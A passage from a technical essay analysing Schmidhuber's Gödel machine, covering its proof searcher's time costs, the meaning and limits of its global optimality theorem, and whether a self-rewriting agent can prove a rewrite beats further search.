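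Proof search can even delay rewards for any finite time without lowering the machine's score, if the machine lives forever and u does not discount later rewards. The standard formula excludes an endless life by having a last cycle T. Suppose a lever gives a reward of 1 per cycle, and the machine can start pressing it at cycle 1 or first search for proofs for 1,000 cycles. Both total rewards are infinite, so they cannot be used to rank the two plans. If the designer uses the long-run average reward per cycle instead, the plans tie. The late starter's average is 0.999 after a million cycles, 0.999999 after a billion, and 1 in the limit, the same as the early starter's.

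Time spent searching for proofs lowers a Gödel machine's expected utility only if its utility function includes a deadline, a finite life or a discount for later rewards. Without one of these, the machine could have perfectly accurate hardware axioms and prove exactly how long its search will take, but it would still lose no utility by searching, because hardware axioms can't determine whether time affects utility.

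### How the first search divides its time

The utility function lets the machine compare futures, but the machine also needs a way to find proofs. Schmidhuber suggests Bias-Optimal Proof Search (BIOPS) as the initial proof searcher. It adapts Universal Search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973 for problems whose solutions are quick to check. Universal Search runs every possible program, gives each a share of the time, and stops when one produces a solution.

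Levin's method does not work directly for an agent that has to earn reward over a lifetime, because testing one policy's lifetime reward would take the agent's whole life. Proofs avoid this problem because a proof about a policy can be much shorter than a lifetime and is quick to check. BIOPS therefore applies Levin's method to proof techniques.

The designer first gives every proof technique w a probability P(w), called the bias. In a language with K instructions, one natural choice is K^(−l), where l is the number of instructions in w. If K is 32, for example, each additional instruction makes a technique 32 times less probable. The techniques are self-delimiting, meaning none is the beginning of another, so their probabilities add up to no more than 1.

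BIOPS then works in phases, numbered i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In phase i, it takes every technique with P(w) ≥ 2^(−i) and does two things:

1. It runs w until w stops, makes an error, or has used 2^i · P(w) steps.
2. It undoes whatever w wrote in the scratch area, which takes about as long as running w did, at most.

A technique can break out of this loop only by calling check() with a proved target theorem and enough time left. Otherwise BIOPS goes on to the next technique. Since the techniques' probabilities add up to at most 1, the runs in phase i take at most 2^i steps in total.

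For example, a technique of two instructions in a 32-instruction language has a probability of 2^(−10), or 1/1,024. Suppose it needs 1,000 steps to complete its proof.

| Phase | Steps for this technique | Most steps for all techniques, from phase 1 on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 1,022 | P(w) is still below 2^(−9) |
| 10 | 1 | 2,046 | Stopped early |
| 15 | 32 | 65,534 | Stopped early |
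| 19 | 512 | 1,048,574 | Stopped early |
| 20 | 1,024 | 2,097,150 | Finds the proof |

BIOPS finds the proof after at most about 2.1 million steps, although the technique needs only 1,000, because nearly all the other steps are spent on other techniques. Restarting the technique in each phase adds very little. The unsuccessful runs in phases 10 to 19 add up to 1,023 steps, which only doubles the time spent on this technique, and restarting saves BIOPS from storing thousands of half-finished runs. Undoing the other techniques' effects could roughly double the total, and the policy e also uses some of the machine's cycles.

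Restarting a proof technique can change its result, because the technique can read the machine's inputs and memory. It may produce one proof at cycle 5,000 and a different one at cycle 5,000,000. In earlier uses of Universal Search, the same program always gave the same result. A proof that arrives late may also be worthless, for instance if it shows that the robot should have left for the shop by 8.10.

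### What the speed guarantee leaves out

Schmidhuber's Theorem 5.1 states that if some unknown technique w can produce a proof of difficulty k in at most f(k) steps, no matter when it starts, then BIOPS needs at most O(f(k)) steps. This means at most a constant times f(k), where the constant is the same for every k.

BIOPS succeeds no later than the first phase in which 2^i · P(w) reaches f(k). In that phase, 2^i is less than 2f(k)/P(w), except when w succeeds in the first phase that admits it. The earlier phases together take less time than the last one, so the runs take at most about 4f(k)/P(w) steps in total. P(w) does not depend on k, so 1/P(w) is part of the theorem's constant.

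This constant can be enormous. The next table gives the most steps BIOPS could need in the 32-instruction language, again for a technique that completes its proof in 1,000 steps. The times assume a billion steps per second.

| Instructions in the technique | P(w) | Phase of success | Most steps needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2^(−10) | 20 | 2.1 million | 2 milliseconds |
| 5 | 2^(−25) | 35 | 69 billion | 69 seconds |
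| 10 | 2^(−50) | 60 | 2.3 × 10^18 | 73 years |
| 15 | 2^(−75) | 85 | 7.7 × 10^25 | 2.5 billion years |

Fifteen instructions is very short for a program that has to prove a fact about the rest of a machine's lifetime. BIOPS still has an advantage over HSEARCH and AIXI(t,l), because it searches through programs that write proofs, while they search through the proofs themselves. Their search takes time exponential in the length of the proof, whereas the time BIOPS takes depends on the length of the program and how long it runs, and a short program with a loop can write a proof of a million lines. This advantage is limited to proofs that a short program can produce.

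Theorem 5.1 also covers a family of increasingly difficult problems, all of which w can solve, whereas a machine looking for its first rewrite has only one problem and one lifetime in which to solve it. For a single problem, the theorem guarantees only that BIOPS takes a finite number of steps, which may be more than T. It is more informative that BIOPS is nearly "bias-optimal", meaning that no technique gets much less than its probability times the total search time. A technique with a probability of 2^(−50) gets roughly a 2^(−50) share of the search, and if that is not enough to finish the proof within the machine's lifetime, the machine never finds it.

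Schmidhuber criticises Universal Search, HSEARCH and AIXI(t,l) for slowdowns that O() notation hides, and puts the typical factor far above 10^1000. The initial BIOPS has the same weakness, since its factor in the 32-instruction language passes 10^1000 for techniques of about 665 instructions. He answers that the machine, unlike the other systems, can rewrite its searcher, because u concerns actual rewards and a huge constant reduces them. He writes that once the machine has made a useful rewrite early in its life, the limits of O()-optimality "need not be an issue any more". That is true, but BIOPS has to find the first rewrite at its original speed.

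If the first rewrite leaves the searcher intact, later searches can go faster. Schmidhuber suggests using his Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, or OOPS, which keeps successful techniques for reuse. It spends half of its time on techniques that begin with the most recent successful one and half on fresh techniques. For example, the machine may have found a ten-instruction technique, and the next proof may need the same ten instructions plus two more. Under BIOPS, the longer technique has a probability of 2^(−60). In the half of its time that OOPS spends extending the old technique, the first ten instructions are already in place, so only the last two have to be guessed, with a probability of 2^(−10).

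This doesn't help with the first proof, but the designer can make that proof easier to find by adding useful theorems to A as axioms, so that the searcher doesn't have to derive them. Schmidhuber ends his paper by asking which theorems to add.

### Valuing search time and controlling it

A utility function with a finite life properly accounts for the time spent searching, but BIOPS does not use this information to choose its next step. That choice depends on the phase number and on P, which the designer chose before the machine started. p(1) also fixes how time is divided between the policy e and the proof searcher. The utility function affects the search only once the machine has proved that some change to the schedule would be an improvement.

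Suppose a machine runs for ten billion cycles and can do nothing better than press a lever, which yields 1 unit of reward for every cycle in which e runs. In p(1), half of the cycles go to e and half to the searcher. The best rewrite is to stop searching and give every cycle to e. If a two-instruction technique can prove this in 1,000 steps, the searcher needs at most 2.1 million steps, during which the machine loses 2.1 million units out of a possible ten billion. If the shortest such technique has five instructions, the search could take up to 69 billion steps, and the machine may well search for its whole lifetime and get only half the possible reward. In both cases, u correctly counts the reward lost to searching from the first cycle on, but the machine can't stop searching until it finds a proof that it should.

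Schmidhuber expects Gödel machines to change how they divide time between the policy and the searcher, and he lists this among the simplest possible rewrites. He also notes that in some "uninteresting" environments the machine may delete its searcher altogether. In the interview with Muehlhauser, Steunebrink notes that the searcher can rewrite the scheduler too. As with any other part, it must first prove that the change is beneficial.

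The fixed schedule also does not adjust for urgency. At 8.00 pm, the robot with the empty fridge needs a proof about the next half hour. BIOPS gives the technique that would find this proof the same amount of time as any other technique of equal probability, including one that leads to a slightly better shopping route next year. P(w) may express how likely a technique is to succeed, but it does not depend on how much reward the resulting rewrite would bring or how soon the machine needs it.

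BIOPS is only one way to start the machine. A designer could instead write a p(1) that stops searching after a while or puts urgent questions first, but the designer would be choosing that rule before the machine had proved anything about it.

### Choosing computations by their value

In Russell and Wefald's rational metareasoning, a program chooses computations by their estimated value from the start. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 1990) summarises the procedure for a program that plays a board game. The program estimates the expected benefit of each computation it could do next, subtracts a penalty for the time it would take, and carries out the one with the highest net value. When no computation has a positive net value, it makes the move that looks best.

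A computation has value only if its result could change which move looks best, however much it would reveal about the position. Russell's program uses this principle to rule out whole branches of the game without examining them.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, turn the choice of computations into a decision problem of its own. Each computation costs c. After any number of them, N, the agent may stop and take the option with the highest estimated value. Its aim is to maximise the expected value of

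(estimated value of the chosen option) − c · N.

One model can describe a robot that has to choose between two shops. Shop A has bread half the time. The robot has no information about shop B, so it treats every probability from 0 to 1 that the shop has bread as equally likely. It can simulate trips to shop B, and each simulation finds bread with shop B's true probability. If s of n simulations find bread, the robot's estimate for shop B is (s + 1)/(n + 2). Finding bread on the actual trip is worth 1, and each simulation subtracts 0.01 from the robot's payoff.

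Without simulation, both shops have an estimated value of ½. One simulation raises the estimate for shop B to ⅔ or lowers it to ⅓, with equal probability. The robot goes to shop B if the estimate rises and to shop A if it falls, so its expected value is ½ × ⅔ + ½ × ½ = 0.583. The simulation adds 0.083, far more than the robot loses by running it.

Suppose the first simulation succeeds. A second would change the estimate for shop B to ¾ or ½, and shop A would not be better in either case. The second simulation therefore has no value by itself, and a robot that looks only one computation ahead stops here. But two failures in a row would lower the estimate to ⅖ and make shop A the better choice. The chance of this is one in six, and switching gains 0.1, so the option of running two more simulations is worth 0.1/6, or about 0.017. The average deduction for running them is only 0.013, because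 the robot needs the second of the two only if the first fails, so it should continue.

Russell and Wefald's usual approximation looks only one step ahead, and Hay and colleagues explain that it tends to stop too early for this reason. *Learning to select computations* (2017) avoids the error by defining a computation's value on the assumption that the agent continues optimally afterwards, and subtracting the cost of all the computations this involves. However, that value is much harder to calculate.

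Hay and colleagues also prove limits on how long a well-controlled search can last. In the shop example, the best policy never runs more than 22 simulations. In general, the average number of computations under the best policy is at most the benefit of perfect information divided by c. BIOPS has no such limit and keeps starting new phases until it finds a proof or the machine's life ends.

The approximate method worked well in the board game Othello. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, showed that the one-step assumption does not hold in general, but their program clearly beat alpha-beta search, a standard method that looks a fixed number of moves ahead and skips branches that cannot affect the result. Russell's improved version won six games and lost two against an alpha-beta program that looked six moves ahead, and it examined about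 76,000 positions to its opponent's 4.6 million. Eight games are too few to show which program played better, but the sixtyfold difference in positions is large. The count does not include the time Russell's program spent deciding which positions to examine.

That omission matters because choosing computations is itself a computation. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, observe that finding the best sequence of computations is often harder than solving the original problem. Russell's Othello program avoids this difficulty by using approximations and tables calculated before the game, so that each choice is quick. Its rule for valuing computations, like the schedule in BIOPS, comes from the designer, and the program never checks whether the rule is worth the time it takes. BIOPS, by contrast, uses almost no time to decide what to try next, and may waste nearly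 all of its time as a result.

Russell and Subramanian conclude that designers should optimise the program rather than each computation. They call an agent bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on the same hardware in the same environment. A Gödel machine also compares whole programs, since u covers everything that p or its replacement would do from now on, including any further search. But the designer of a bounded-optimal agent can look for the best program before the agent starts, while a Gödel machine has to spend part of its own lifetime looking for a better one. For example, it could replace BIOPS with a searcher that estimates the value of each proof technique before running it, but BIOPS would first have to find a proof that this is an improvement.

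## What the global optimality theorem proves

Every proof that leads to a rewrite ends in a target theorem. In Schmidhuber's notation it reads

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = '1'), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = '0'), Env(t₁)].

switchbit is a single bit of the state. It starts at 0, and setting it to 1 commits the machine to running switchprog. The sign ⊕ stands for a substitution: s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = '1') is the state at cycle t₁ with a 1 in that bit, whatever the bit really holds, and with no other change. In words, the machine can expect more reward from cycle t₁ on if switchbit is 1 at that cycle than if it is 0.

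The candidate rewrite, switchprog, does not appear in the formula, and target theorems differ only in t₁. The formula still depends on switchprog because the machine stores it in memory, which is part of s(t₁). A proof technique therefore has to predict some of the machine's memory. In Schmidhuber's sketch, it first proves that at cycle t₁ switchprog will be, say, 011010 and p will still be p(1). It then proves that if memory holds those values at t₁, the inequality is true. The target theorem follows by modus ponens.

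### A deadline inside the theorem

The theorem names a future cycle because the machine keeps running while it proves things, and the value of a rewrite depends on how much life remains. A theorem about the present cycle would be out of date before the machine could act on it. The proof technique instead chooses a cycle t₁ that still lies ahead, and the instruction check() makes sure that the machine meets it:

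1. It tests whether the last theorem in the proof has the form of a target theorem.
2. It works out whether it can still set switchbit before the clock reaches t₁. If not, it stops, and the search continues.
3. It sets switchbit to 1, which no other instruction can do.
4. It reads the clock repeatedly until t₁ has passed, so that the bit really is 1 at the cycle in the theorem.
5. It hands control to switchprog.

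Suppose a proof technique starts at cycle 5,000,000 and sets t₁ = 6,000,000. If it finishes at cycle 5,990,000, check() sets the bit, waits almost 10,000 cycles and then starts the rewrite. If it finishes at cycle 6,000,001, the proof is valid but useless, and the machine needs another one with a later t₁.

A technique can gain time by setting t₁ to a distant cycle, but then the machine may have to wait. The target theorem does not count this wait, because both sides of the inequality begin at t₁. For example, a rewrite might double the machine's income from 1 unit per cycle to 2. If the technique sets t₁ a million cycles later than necessary, the machine loses a million units, but the inequality is still true because it compares switching at t₁ only with not switching at t₁, not with switching earlier.

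### Two states that differ in one bit

The substitution also avoids a problem for machines that can prove facts about their own behaviour. Suppose the target theorem were an ordinary conditional, such as "If switchbit is 1 at t₁, the machine will earn more than 100." In standard logic, a conditional is true whenever its first half is false. In a deterministic environment, as Schmidhuber points out, the value of switchbit at every cycle is fixed in advance, and a machine that knows its own code might be able to prove that the bit will be 0. It could then prove the conditional with any amount in the second half, whether more than a million or less than zero.

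Schmidhuber's formula compares the values of two states. The transition function F gives the next state for every possible state, including states that never occur, so it determines the future that would follow from a 1 in switchbit as fully as the future that follows from a 0. A proof that the bit will be 0 therefore gives no information about the value of the future with a 1.

This works only if the bit's value affects what the machine does. In the steps above, check() transfers control after t₁ without rereading switchbit, so resetting the bit to 0 at t₁ would not necessarily stop the rewrite. This is part of the gap that Steunebrink and Schmidhuber later closed by representing the two courses of action in the formula as continuations. The designer must also define u by running F forward from the altered state. If u instead treats that state as an observation, and the state has probability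 zero, the expected value is undefined.

Puzzles about prediction remain, such as when someone has forecast the machine's decision and already paid it, or not, based on that forecast. Both sides of the inequality then contain the same payment, so the payment cannot count for or against the rewrite.

### The theorem and its proof

Schmidhuber's Theorem 4.1 covers any utility function that the designer can formalise, and it assumes that A is consistent. Under these conditions, a rewrite that follows from a proved target theorem is "globally optimal in the following sense": running it has higher utility than "waiting for the proof searcher to produce an alternative *switchprog* later". Schmidhuber's proof takes one paragraph. Written out in steps, it goes as follows:

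1. The designer has expressed u in the language of A, so the target theorem is a statement that A might prove.
2. The searcher has proved it from A, for a cycle that check() can still meet.
3. The left side of the inequality is the utility of running switchprog.
4. The right side is the utility of the waiting alternative. It therefore includes the value of all the rewrites that the unchanged searcher would find later, and the time it takes to find them.
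5. A is consistent, so the inequality is true.
6. Running switchprog therefore has higher utility than waiting.

The important step is the fourth, an observation about what the formula means. Once a reader accepts it, the conclusion restates the target theorem. The fifth step is a mistake, but a stronger assumption can repair it.

Schmidhuber uses the fourth step to argue that the machine is not greedy, even though the formula contains only one rewrite. A greedy machine would take the first improvement it found and could miss a better one. In the earlier example, a machine with a million cycles left could double its income at once or wait 400,000 cycles for a rewrite that would triple it. A greedy machine would double its income at once, because that beats changing nothing. A Gödel machine has to compare the rewrite with waiting, which is worth more here, so the target theorem is false and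 the machine keeps searching.

A rewrite can also change the searcher, and the new searcher may later change itself again. According to Schmidhuber, a single theorem is still enough to justify the rewrite, because the left side of the inequality covers the rest of the machine's life after it, including every further rewrite that the new version would make. The machine therefore doesn't need separate theorems about improvements, improvements to its way of improving, and so on.

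In the Serious Science lecture, he raises the worry that the theorem seems to concern only the first change, and asks what stops later changes from being destructive. His written reply is that the machine makes the first change only if it is provably useful for all future changes. That claim is stronger than the inequality, which guarantees only a higher expected total. Suppose a new searcher has a 90% chance of making a later rewrite that adds 300 to the total, and a 10% chance of making one that subtracts 500. On average it adds 270 − 50 = 220, so the machine may accept the searcher despite the 10% chance of a destructive rewrite.

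The machine may also replace its utility function, the standard by which it compares rewrites, if the new function is provably better according to the old one. The theorem then proves that later rewrites are optimal only according to the new function.

### Optimal compared with what?

"Globally optimal" suggests the best of all possible programs, but the theorem compares a rewrite only with waiting. Suppose a machine has these options at cycle t₁:

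| Course of action | Expected reward from t₁ on |
|---|---|
| Leave p unchanged and keep searching | 90 |
| Run the rewrite that the searcher has found | 100 |
| Run the best program that the hardware could hold | 1,000 |

The unchanged searcher would never find the best program. The shortest proof technique that leads to it might have fifteen instructions, for example, which could take BIOPS billions of years to reach. Waiting is therefore worth 90, so the target theorem is true and the rewrite worth 100 is globally optimal in Schmidhuber's sense. If the rewrite also deletes the searcher, the machine loses any chance of reaching 1,000. The survey *2006* (2007), which covers the history and future of AI, explicitly extends the claim of global optimality to "even those rewrites that destroy the proof searcher". This is correct if optimal means better than waiting, because the searcher would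 not have found the best program anyway.

A small chance of finding the best program can change the decision. If the unchanged searcher would find it with probability q, and the delay is short enough to ignore, then waiting is worth

1,000q + 90(1 − q).

If the chance is 1%, waiting is worth 99.1 and the machine should accept the rewrite. If it is 2%, waiting is worth 108.2 and the machine should keep searching. The break-even point is about 1.1%. To accept the rewrite, the machine has to prove that its own searcher's chance is below that, and it is difficult to determine whether it can.

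The standard also depends on how good the searcher is. If a better searcher raised the value of waiting to 300, the rewrite worth 100 would no longer qualify. If the searcher were useless, waiting would be worth only what e earns, and any improvement on e would be globally optimal. The theorem still holds for a machine with a bad searcher, but it guarantees much less than it does for a machine with a good one. The standard for Russell and Subramanian's bounded-optimal agent does not vary with the quality of a searcher, since it requires that no other program on the same hardware do better.

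Schmidhuber states these limits. He calls the rewrites optimal "relative to the provability restrictions", and in the introduction to the 2003 report he adds the limits on resources and the initial search strategy. He is less careful in the conclusion, where he writes that if no provably good way of rewriting p(1) exists, "then humans will not find one either". This would follow only for humans who reason from the same axioms as the machine. An engineer who knows something that A leaves out might find a good rewrite.

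The comparison is also between expected rewards, not actual ones. Schmidhuber gives the example of a rewrite that makes the machine run experiments to learn about its environment. The experiments may show that the old behaviour was best all along, in which case the machine has lost some time. The rewrite was still optimal in the theorem's sense if its expected utility was higher when the machine made it.

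### Accepting changes that are no worse

Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed target theorem, with ≥ in place of >. A machine that uses it rewrites itself as soon as it has proved that the change will not make things worse. The corresponding optimality theorem is that running switchprog has utility at least as high as waiting.

Schmidhuber uses the relaxed version in the supermarket example, where the rewrite only sends the robot out tonight and leaves other decisions for later. Suppose the unchanged searcher would find the same rewrite five minutes later, and the robot would still reach the shop in time. If nothing else depends on those five minutes, leaving now and waiting have the same utility, so the strict target theorem is false. Under the strict version, the robot has to wait until further delay would lower its utility, while the relaxed version lets it leave at once.

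Accepting ties also allows rewrites that achieve nothing. If the only reward comes at the end of the machine's life, as in the search for a short round trip, flipping an unused bit of memory may be provably no worse than waiting. A series of such changes never lowers expected utility as long as the relaxed target theorem is true each time, but it may never raise it either.

### Consistent axioms and true theorems

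The fifth step of the proof goes from "A is consistent" to "the inequality is true", which does not follow. Suppose that a lever will be within reach only at cycle t₁, and that an environment axiom gives the reward for pulling it as 1,000 when the actual reward is 0. No other axiom concerns the lever, so A is still consistent. The searcher finds a rewrite that gives up everything else to pull the lever, and proves that this is worth 1,000, while waiting is worth 90. The machine carries out the rewrite and gets 0. All the theorem's premises are true in this case, but its conclusion is false.

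Schmidhuber presents the step in reverse, which makes the gap harder to see. He argues that if the current switchprog were not the best, the searcher could not prove that running it leads to a higher expected reward, "assuming axiomatic consistency". But a consistent A can prove a false inequality, as long as it does not also prove that the inequality is false.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) take the same step in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. They describe a self-improving program based on Kleene's recursion theorem and show that a version of it makes exactly the same rewrites as a Gödel machine. They then extend the optimality theorem to their program, arguing that consistency "turns the proof into a true utility comparison". Their optimality result depends on this claim, though the equivalence between the two designs does not.

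Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, give the right condition for a similar agent, which is that its theory is sound. Their agent has a fallback policy and a component called the suggester, which may propose a different action. The agent takes the proposed action only if the suggester supplies a valid proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as that of the fallback. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the agent does at least as well as its fallback policy, as long as the theorems of its theory "are actually true". The proof of Theorem 4.1 would work if the theorem assumed soundness instead of consistency.

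In some cases, A only needs to be consistent. Suppose the machine has a finite life, and the axioms about its hardware, initial state, environment and rewards are true and detailed enough to determine both futures, or at least the probabilities of a finite number of possible futures. Each side of the inequality is then a finite sum, which a long enough calculation would give exactly, and A can reproduce that calculation line by line. If the inequality were false, A could prove that it was false, and would be inconsistent if it also proved it true. A consistent A therefore cannot prove the inequality if it is false, even if some of A's purely mathematical axioms are false.

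A false mathematical axiom can do damage when the machine's lifetime is unlimited. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains. So adding the false axiom "some string is a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of arithmetic" to ordinary arithmetic does not create a contradiction. If it did, arithmetic could prove that no such string exists, and so prove its own consistency.

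Suppose A contains this axiom together with a true description of the machine and its world. At cycle t₁, and only then, someone offers the machine a bet. If it accepts, it gives up all other income but will receive 1,000 if it ever presents a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of arithmetic. The utility function adds up all rewards, however late they come. A proves that a program that checks every string in turn will eventually win the bet, so accepting is worth 1,000 and declining is worth, say, 90. The machine accepts, searches forever and earns nothing.

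With a finite life, the machine would have to prove that the search succeeds before cycle T. If A is consistent, it cannot prove this, because a finite calculation shows it to be false. The bet goes wrong because A can prove that a suitable string exists but can never produce one. Logicians call a theory 1-consistent if it never proves that some number has a property that a calculation can check when no number has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats 1-consistency as a stronger condition than consistency. A machine with a 1-consistent theory would not accept the bet.

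The relaxed target theorem is safer here. Fallenstein and Soares study an agent that runs forever and discounts later rewards so that the total stays finite. They show that "option a is at least as good as option b" is equivalent to a statement about finite stretches of time: for every T and T′, what option a earns up to step T, plus the most it could still earn afterwards, is at least what option b earns up to step T′. If a were worse than b, the inequality would fail for some T and T′, and a finite calculation would reveal it.

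A consistent theory then cannot prove the opposite, provided it describes the rewards correctly and in enough detail. This follows from a standard fact that the MIT notes *First Incompleteness Theorem* also use. If some number has a property that a calculation can check, even a very weak theory of arithmetic, and every theory that includes it, can prove that such a number exists.

So for an agent with discounted, computable rewards, consistency is enough for the relaxed target theorem but not for the strict one. With the strict version, the machine can at worst mistake a tie for an improvement, because anything that A proves to be better it also proves to be at least as good, and that weaker statement is true.

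All these exceptions depend on true axioms about the machine and its surroundings. A false axiom about the hardware can do similar damage to the false environment axiom in the lever example. Probabilistic axioms can be false too. Schmidhuber notes that they avoid some questions of consistency, because an event can fail to happen without contradicting a theorem that gave it a probability below 1. But that makes consistency an even weaker test of whether the axioms are true. An axiom that gives the lever a 99% chance of paying 1,000 is logically compatible with any number of failures, however wrong it is.

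### Machines that never rewrite themselves

The theorem applies only to rewrites that the machine carries out. If A is too weak to prove any target theorem, the machine runs p(1) until its life ends, and the theorem holds vacuously because there are no rewrites to compare with waiting.

Schmidhuber writes that whether the machine ever proves a target theorem depends on the environment and the utility function. He expects some proofs to be easy. For example, the machine might find a way to double the speed of a subroutine in its proof searcher. It only has to show whether making the change has higher utility than leaving it out, without calculating either utility, and he thinks this may be easy if the change takes a negligible part of the machine's life. The machine ignores useful changes that can't be proved useful from its axioms, A.

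*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) distinguishes two guarantees for a self-improving system. Reliability means, roughly, that the changes it accepts are good, and progress means that it finds and accepts good changes. The paper classes the Gödel machine among systems that require a proof before each change. It concludes that such guarantees cannot hold in general, but that a designer can recover them by suitably limiting the programs involved. Theorem 4.1, with soundness in place of consistency, guarantees only reliability.

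In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) replace formal proof with a statistical test of whether a change improves performance on a chosen measure. If that measure stays fixed, the performance of the version in use never falls, with high probability. They state that this does not guarantee that the system will find any improvements.

Theorem 4.1 also sets no time limit for the first rewrite. A machine with a life of 100 years could make its first rewrite in the last hour, and that rewrite could be globally optimal. Until then, the machine would earn only what e earned in its share of the cycles, and the theorem places no lower bound on that amount.

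## Whether the machine can prove that a rewrite beats further search

One way to prove a target theorem is to find an upper bound on the value of waiting that the value of the rewrite exceeds. The rewrite's value is often manageable to analyse, because the searcher can look for a simple switchprog. The machine cannot choose a simpler waiting alternative, which includes every rewrite that the searcher would find in the rest of the machine's life.

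The machine can rarely simulate that future, because it would need all its future inputs in advance and would have to finish the simulation before cycle t₁. It therefore has to derive an upper limit on the value of waiting from some general fact about the environment, the searcher or the rewrite.

### A lever that pays the maximum

A cap on reward is one such fact. Schmidhuber's example of an easy proof is a world with a lever. The policy e is AIXI(t,l), which is still in its long set-up phase and earns nothing. The rewrite interrupts it and starts pressing the lever.

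Suppose that no cycle can yield more than 1 unit of reward, that the lever yields 1 unit for each cycle the machine presses it, and that a million cycles remain from t₁ on. The rewrite needs ten cycles to start pressing, so it is worth 999,990. If the machine waits, it gets nothing until a later rewrite interrupts the set-up phase. That rewrite would have to go through check(), which takes, say, at least 100 cycles. The other 999,900 cycles can yield at most 1 unit each, so waiting is worth at most 999,900, and the target theorem is true.

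This proof doesn't have to list the rewrites the searcher might find, because the cap limits all of them. Under the relaxed target theorem, which accepts ties, the cap alone would be enough for a rewrite that starts pressing immediately.

A machine that reads its reward from a fixed number of bits has a maximum reward. An eight-bit reward, for example, cannot exceed 255 if the bits represent an ordinary whole number. But this maximum is enough to prove that a rewrite beats further search only when the rewrite's reward would come close to it.

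### From 0.1 to 0.2

Suppose a machine has the same cap and million cycles left, but no lever. Its policy e earns 0.1 units per cycle. The searcher has found a policy that earns 0.2, and the rewrite would install that policy and delete the searcher. The rewrite is worth 200,000 units, ignoring the time it takes. Waiting is worth 100,000 if the searcher never finds anything else. The cap shows only that waiting is worth at most 1,000,000, so the machine can't use it to prove that the rewrite is better.

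If the searcher would find a rewrite d cycles from now that earns r per cycle for the rest of the machine's life, waiting is worth

0.1d + r(1,000,000 − d).

This is more than 200,000 whenever the searcher is quick enough:

| Reward per cycle after the later rewrite | Waiting is better if the searcher finds it within about |
|---|---|
| 0.21 | 91,000 cycles |
| 0.3 | 500,000 cycles |
| 0.5 | 750,000 cycles |
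| 1 | 889,000 cycles |

To prove the target theorem, the machine must rule out every case in the table, every case in between, and any series of smaller rewrites that adds up to as much. If the future is uncertain, it must show that these cases are unlikely enough. For example, a one-in-nine chance of finding, almost at once, a rewrite that earns 1 per cycle is enough to make waiting worth 200,000.

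One way to exclude them is to prove that no program on this hardware could earn much more than 0.2 per cycle in this environment, which is a far stronger result than finding a policy that earns 0.2. Another is to prove that the searcher will not find a better program in time. BIOPS tests proof techniques in a fixed order, so the machine can work out which ones BIOPS would test in that time. It would then have to show what each one produces, which may take as much work as running them.

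If A is consistent, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out a general proof in A that A contains no proof of a better rewrite. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so a proof in A that some target theorem has no proof in A would amount to a proof of A's own consistency. The theorem doesn't rule out such a proof for a limited number of cycles, since a long enough calculation shows what the searcher will have found by then, but the machine has to finish that calculation before t₁.

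### Rewrites that leave the searcher alone

The comparison becomes much easier if the rewrite improves e and lets the searcher carry on. Schmidhuber expects that in many cases the machine will not abandon proof search, and he remarks that limited rewrites may often be easier to prove useful than total ones. The arithmetic supports him. If the searcher finds the same later rewrite at the same cycle either way, the totals are:

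- waiting: 0.1d + r(1,000,000 − d)
- improving e now: 0.2d + r(1,000,000 − d)

The difference is 0.1d however much reward the later rewrite brings, because that unknown amount appears on both sides and cancels. The machine therefore doesn't have to bound or predict its own discoveries.

In practice the cancellation is not exact. Suppose the rewrite takes ten cycles, during which the machine neither earns nor searches. This delays every later discovery by ten cycles, and the gain falls to 0.1d − 10r. Since r is at most 1, the gain is still positive whenever d is above 100. The machine therefore has to prove that no excellent discovery will come in the next 100 cycles, compared with the next 889,000 if it deletes the searcher.

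Even this assumes that a short delay affects only the time at which the searcher finds a proof. Schmidhuber points out that a proof technique that starts later may produce a different proof. It may also take longer. For example, suppose a technique needs 1,020 steps in a phase of BIOPS that allows it 1,024. If it starts ten cycles later, it reads a different input and needs 1,030. BIOPS then cuts it off and doesn't return to it until the next phase, which could be more than a million steps away.

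A new policy also changes the input the machine receives. For example, the old e might wander around a building and, at cycle 300,000, pass a notice with the code to a room that contains a lever. A proof technique that reads the code from the input would then find a rewrite that earns 1 per cycle, so keeping the old e until then would earn 30,000 + 700,000 = 730,000. The new e earns 0.2 per cycle by staying in one room, where the same searcher never gets the code, so the total is 200,000. The machine has to show that such losses cannot happen, or that on average they don't outweigh its gains. This requires axioms about how its actions affect the information it receives.

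### The supermarket and the faster subroutine

Schmidhuber's supermarket robot illustrates a limited rewrite whose consequences soon follow. The walk takes twenty minutes, so the robot has to leave by 8.10. Let t₁ be 8.10 and let dinner be worth 10 units. The robot can keep searching for proofs as it walks, so it can find most of what the searcher might find whether it goes or stays. Staying has an advantage only if the robot gains something from being at home during the trip, which takes about forty minutes. The robot therefore needs a limit on that gain only for those forty minutes, not for the rest of its life. If the axioms limit the gain to 3 units, and the trip has no other disadvantage, leaving is better by at least 7.

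That limit still needs a justification, because a neighbour might turn up at 8.15 with a better dinner, or a car might hit the robot on the way. Schmidhuber writes that near-future consequences of this kind "should be easily provable", perhaps in a way related to how people prove the advantages of an action to themselves, but he gives neither axioms nor a proof for the example. People usually set off for the shop because they think such surprises are unlikely. A machine can reason in the same way if A contains suitable probabilities, but the designer has to supply either those probabilities or assumptions from which the machine can derive them.

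His example of a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher raises the opposite difficulty. Here the future search does not cancel, because the rewrite changes its speed. To keep the numbers simple, suppose the whole searcher becomes twice as fast and the machine earns nothing during the 1,000 cycles it takes to install the change.

| What the old searcher would find | Waiting | Installing the faster searcher |
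|---|---|---|
| A rewrite that earns 1 per cycle, after 400,000 cycles | 640,000 | 819,000 |
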